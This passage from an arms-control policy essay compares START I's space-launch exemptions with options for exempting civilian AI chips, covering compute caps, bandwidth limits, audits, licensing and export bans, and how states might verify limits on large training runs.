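A cap on exempt chips should therefore start from the time others need to notice a violation and respond. If *L* is the largest permitted training run and *T* is that time in seconds, the number of exempt chips should be no more than

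*N* = *L* ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × *T*)

where 4 × 10¹⁴ is the number of operations an H100 performs per second at 40 percent of its peak speed. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and a year to respond, the cap is about 7,900 chips. With a limit of 10²⁵ it is about 790.

| Exempt H100-equivalents | Share of 20 million | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (the MIRI draft's limit for an unmonitored cluster) | 0.00008% | 50 years | 500 years |
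| 760 (the US threshold for rented chips) | 0.004% | 1 year | 10 years |
| 7,900 | 0.04% | 5 weeks | 1 year |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 3 days | 29 days |
| 250,000 | 1.25% | 28 hours | 12 days |

The lower limit now looks more appropriate. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP alone could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June 2026 the company has recommended 10²⁵ FLOP as the threshold for regulating large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That expected effect on Anthropic makes its recommendation more credible, although the recommendation concerns domestic regulation, not a ceiling agreed between states.

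Any such cap would also need regular cuts as training methods improve. At the rate the MIRI draft assumes, a cap of 7,900 chips would have to fall to about 900 within two years. START's parties faced no such trend, and the one known change to their caps, in 2001, was an increase.

Who gets the exemption also matters. START I's cap applied to a whole country. If each company could instead have 790 exempt chips, a hundred companies could pool theirs and reach 10²⁵ FLOP in less than four days. A national total would prevent this, but then the government would have to decide which companies and universities got the exempt chips.

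### Matching chips to declared use

At a START I space launch facility, a country could generally keep no more missiles than it had launchers. A comparable rule for AI would limit a company's exempt chips to the number its declared civilian service requires.

Suppose a company runs a model with 100 billion parameters and generates a trillion tokens a day for its customers. At two operations per parameter for each token, this takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP a day. If the chips run at 10 percent of their peak speed, which is plausible when memory is the bottleneck, the company needs about 23,000 H100s. At 40 percent it needs fewer than 6,000. A regulator would have trouble checking which figure is right, so a company whose chips run at 40 percent could claim 10 percent and justify four times as many chips as it needs.

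A company also needs extra chips for busy hours. If peak demand is twice the average, a company that really does run at 10 percent can honestly ask for 46,000 chips, half of which will be idle on average. If it used the idle half for training at 40 percent of peak speed, it would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months. Missiles posed no such problem, because a missile fired as a weapon could not be reused to launch a satellite.

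One answer is to check what the chips did instead of how many the company needed. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log every job with its chip hours and type of work, submit to audits and publish the totals. In one of the paper's examples, a company uses 66 percent of its computing for research on new capabilities. In another, where the company is deliberately slowing down, it uses 20 percent for that research and 51 percent to serve customers.

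Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method could not reliably verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent with additional measures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025. If the 6 percent applies to a company's total, auditors could still miss the work of about 100,000 H100s, enough for 10²⁶ FLOP in a month.

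### Distance and bandwidth

START I required space launch facilities to be at least 100 kilometers from missile bases, so that moving a missile between them would take hours in view of satellites. Distance does not separate AI chips in the same way, because data travels 100 kilometers through optical fiber in half a millisecond. A useful rule for chips would instead limit how much data they can exchange.

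The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would let its technical body set such a limit, restricting the speed and delay of connections between chips to distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training. An example suggests why this could work. Suppose two data centers train copies of a 100-billion-parameter model and combine their adjustments after every step. At two bytes per parameter, each exchange is 200 gigabytes, which takes 27 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second. A training step normally takes seconds. Sending customers a trillion tokens a day, at four bytes per token, needs only about 0.4 gigabits per second. A limit of one gigabit per second would therefore let a chatbot service keep running but make ordinary joint training impractically slow.

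Inspectors would have to apply the limit between groups of chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so even at one byte per parameter this model needs at least two closely connected chips just to answer a question. Setting the right group size would be hard, because larger models need larger groups.

Developers could also switch to methods that need less bandwidth between sites. Data centers can train separately for hours before combining their results, with some loss of efficiency. Reinforcement learning also needs little bandwidth if one data center generates the answers and another learns from them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* anticipates that if states banned large runs, violators might spread their training over many places to hide it. A bandwidth limit would slow such training, much as the 100-kilometer rule slowed the movement of missiles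 without preventing it.

The MIRI draft also allows limits on numerical precision to separate AI from other computing. Many scientific simulations need 64-bit numbers, while AI mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. A chip that could do only high-precision arithmetic efficiently would resemble START I's mobile launchers for purpose-built space rockets, which could not hold an ICBM. Such a chip would be easier to exempt than a general-purpose one, but it would be of little use for running a chatbot.

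### A banned act and advance notice

For chips, the closest equivalent to START I's ban on reentry-vehicle tests is a ban on training runs above an agreed size.

After testing a reentry vehicle, a country still had to produce the missile and put it into service, so the test gave the other side advance warning. With AI, the developer has the model as soon as the training run ends, so monitors would have to detect a violation during the run. With 250,000 chips, they might have less than two weeks.

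The ban also needs a measure of size. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. A company would not cross a limit until it had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

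Kaplan welcomed the data but pointed out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but a lower score, 137 against 149. The companies measured loss on different data and test settings varied, so small differences mean little. Still, a limit on pretraining alone would give developers a reason to do more reinforcement learning. Counting the FLOP in both stages would close this loophole, though it would not account for better methods.

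Anthropic prefers to combine measures of what the finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to developing new systems. Independent evaluators would have access to the company's internal processes. START I's space-launch rules, by contrast, did not require either side to examine payloads.

Advance notice would be easy to require for AI chips but hard to check. A government could require a company to report a large training run before it begins, or a decision to move chips from serving customers to training. Notice of a missile launch was useful because the other side would detect the launch anyway and could compare it with the announcement. The other side would probably not detect a training run without access to the company's logs or chips.

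Notice of new data centers would be easier to verify, since a large one takes many months to build. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a database that relies on satellite images and building permits, covers 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. A reporting duty would also have some value for training runs, because the government would not have to prove what a company intended to do with a model, only that it failed to report the run.

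### Why chips are harder to exempt than boosters

Civilian use does not consume chips the way a space launch used up a missile. A cluster of 100,000 H100s that lasted five years could complete about 60 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, and spending one of those years answering customers' questions would still leave time for about 48. Chips do become less important with age. Epoch AI notes that the stock grows so fast that the last two years of shipments would make up most of it even if chips never wore out.

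Launches were also very hard to hide. A data center with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide as well, since the chips alone can draw 70 megawatts and the whole facility about twice that. But running a busy chatbot and training a model can use similar amounts of power, so satellite images could show an analyst where the building is but not what the chips are doing. START I could keep inspectors out of space launch facilities because satellites could count the launchers and detect the launches. If an AI agreement kept inspectors out of exempt data centers, it would hide the activity it was supposed to limit.

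The verification literature therefore relies on access. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using security cameras to detect tampering and checking new data centers for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips. It also suggests using inspections, suppliers' records, infrared images, news reports and social media posts to find secret clusters. Most of these methods show where chips are. When inspectors cannot tell what chips are doing, the MIRI draft would require the owner to switch them off and inspectors to keep verifying that they stay off.

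Nuclear history gives some reason for confidence. According to Baker, the strongest systems for checking compliance with arms limits, nuclear test bans and nonproliferation treaties have had no known major failures. But an earlier nonproliferation system, which focused on declared facilities, repeatedly missed secret ones. A START-style list of exempt data centers would have the same weakness unless governments also tracked chips from the factory.

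Rearming a Dnepr took warheads, fittings and at least several hours of work at the silo, while an operator can switch chips to training by loading different software. Training also requires data, suitable code, experienced staff and fast connections. A leading AI company already has all of these, whereas a hospital that rents the same chips to analyze scans probably has none. START I's exemption gave the same allowance to two countries that both had plenty of warheads, but the risk from chips depends much more on who has them.

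The largest difference is the amount of civilian use. Dnepr flew 22 times in 16 years, and 20 launchers on each side were enough to meet the demand for space launches under START I. Most AI computing, by contrast, takes place outside the leading AI laboratories, as You's essay explains. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025 were at most 11 percent of the more than 15 million that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counted worldwide. Not all the rest is civilian, but an exemption for ordinary commercial use would probably cover most of the world's chips, while an exemption capped low enough to prevent a large training run would cover hardly any.

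Concentrated ownership makes AI chips easier to regulate than space launchers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. A regulator could therefore cover most of the stock by dealing with five American companies.

### The case for a capped exemption

Supporters of a capped exemption can argue that regulators should accept a small, known risk in order to leave most people alone. Universities, hospitals and start-ups could use AI chips without explaining their work to an inspector. Even if one of them lied about its purpose, the cap would limit the damage, just as START I's caps limited what a country could gain by arming its space rockets. Inspectors could concentrate on the places where a large run is feasible. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for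 AI* (2025) likewise recommends that any inspections cover only the largest clusters. Inspectors might help protect trade secrets by examining only randomly chosen chips or racks for signs that someone has tampered with remote monitoring.

Pooling exempt clusters is a serious problem for this position. Combining 6,250 clusters of 16 H100s would give 100,000 chips. At $500,000 per cluster, they would cost about $3.1 billion, which a government or a large technology company could afford. The MIRI draft makes such pooling illegal, but nobody would be monitoring the clusters. The scheme would face practical obstacles, including slow connections between clusters, the need to buy thousands of them without attracting attention, and the number of people involved. Better methods of distributed training would weaken some of these obstacles.

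A capped exemption is reasonable for small users, but even one that worked would exclude most of the world's AI computing, including the large civilian services. A chatbot company with 46,000 chips is far above any limit that would give other countries a year to respond, so it would need a different rule.

### The case for counting every chip and licensing uses

New START counted a silo for launching satellites toward the same limit as an empty missile silo, which removed most of the benefit of calling it civilian. An AI agreement could similarly count every advanced chip from the factory onward. Companies could serve their customers freely but would need a license for a large training run. Nobody would have to decide whether a data center was civilian, so a company could not escape the rules by relabeling one.

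The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent for such wide accounting. Baker explains that states without nuclear weapons declare all their nuclear material under the treaty, including fuel for power plants, and inspectors regularly check the accounts. Countries accepted this even though the nuclear industry has valuable secrets. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting large-scale AI development in data centers would cost about the same or less. The concentration of chips in a few companies should also help.

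However, New START limited breakout because it had a ceiling of 800 launchers and bombers. With a register of chips but no ceiling, governments would learn how much computing power their rivals had without reducing it. Any limit would have to come from the licenses. Regulators would need to detect unlicensed training, and Dean and Larsen show how hard it is to classify computing when companies have reasons to mislead auditors. Licensing officials would also have to refuse powerful applicants, and the reported pressure on BIS staff to approve H200 sales faster suggests that they might not.

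The system would also be vulnerable if a country left. When Russia stopped sending New START data in 2023, the United States lost information about missiles that Russia would still have needed time to arm. A government that expelled AI monitors, however, could order its companies to start training the same day. With 250,000 chips, the companies might finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP before other governments had agreed on a response.

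Cost may matter less in future. In 2023, Baker thought states would be less willing to pay to verify AI rules than nuclear ones because AI security was a fairly low priority, but expected this to change if the risks became more pressing. Baker also found that the strongest nuclear verification systems had all grown out of weaker ones. Registering chips could be a first step toward stronger verification, provided governments did not mistake registration for a limit.

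### The case for refusing the distinction

Some missile rules make no exemption for space launch. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime are supposed to refuse most exports of large rockets, whatever the buyer's stated purpose. The regime's guidelines say they are not designed to impede national space programs, as long as those programs could not contribute to delivery systems for weapons of mass destruction. That condition is hard to meet for any rocket that can put a large satellite into orbit.

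The United Nations Security Council went further with North Korea. In Resolution 1718 (2006), it demanded that the country suspend its ballistic missile program. In Resolution 1874 (2009), it demanded that North Korea not launch anything using ballistic missile technology, which also ruled out satellite launches. North Korea put a satellite into orbit in December 2012, and the council condemned the launch the next month. In Resolution 2270 (2016), the council stated explicitly that the ban covered launches North Korea described as satellite or space launches.

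This wording avoids much argument because a launch is a violation at liftoff, so other countries do not need to know what the rocket is carrying. The council used looser language for Iran in Resolution 2231 (2015), which called on the country not to work on ballistic missiles "designed to be capable of delivering nuclear weapons". Iran replied that its missiles were not designed that way, and the dispute shifted to Iran's intentions.

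The argument for treating AI chips this way is strong if a single banned model could cause a catastrophe. An owner can switch chips to training within minutes, so a promise to use them only for inference gives little protection. A government could therefore refuse to sell advanced chips to certain countries for any purpose, or countries could agree to have none. If they also dismantled the chip factories, breakout would be very slow, because a country would have to rebuild the factories first.

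But the missile rules have delayed countries more often than they have stopped them. North Korea launched two more satellites into orbit, in 2016 and 2023. In 1992 the United States imposed sanctions on India's space agency for buying Russian engines that burned liquid hydrogen, a fuel poorly suited to military missiles because it boils away unless kept extremely cold. India developed its own engine of this type and flew it successfully in 2014. The sanctions thus hindered a space program for many years and improved security only slightly.

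Giving up civilian AI would also be a far greater loss than giving up North Korea's satellites. Nobody outside North Korea depended on them, so the Security Council could ban the launches with little harm to its members. Banning advanced chips altogether would end services that companies and individuals around the world use every day.

The missile rules are also one-sided. The Missile Technology Control Regime restricts exports, but its members keep their own space rockets. The United States enforced the ban on North Korean launches while putting its own satellites into orbit on old Minuteman and Peacekeeper motors. US chip policy is similarly one-sided, since American companies can run chatbots on chips that a Chinese company may need a license even to rent in large numbers. Such a policy can slow down a country that has few chips, but it doesn't limit training in the country that has the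 most. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Epoch AI. If the two countries agreed not to exempt civilian computing at home either, the United States would have to give up about seven times as much computing power as China.
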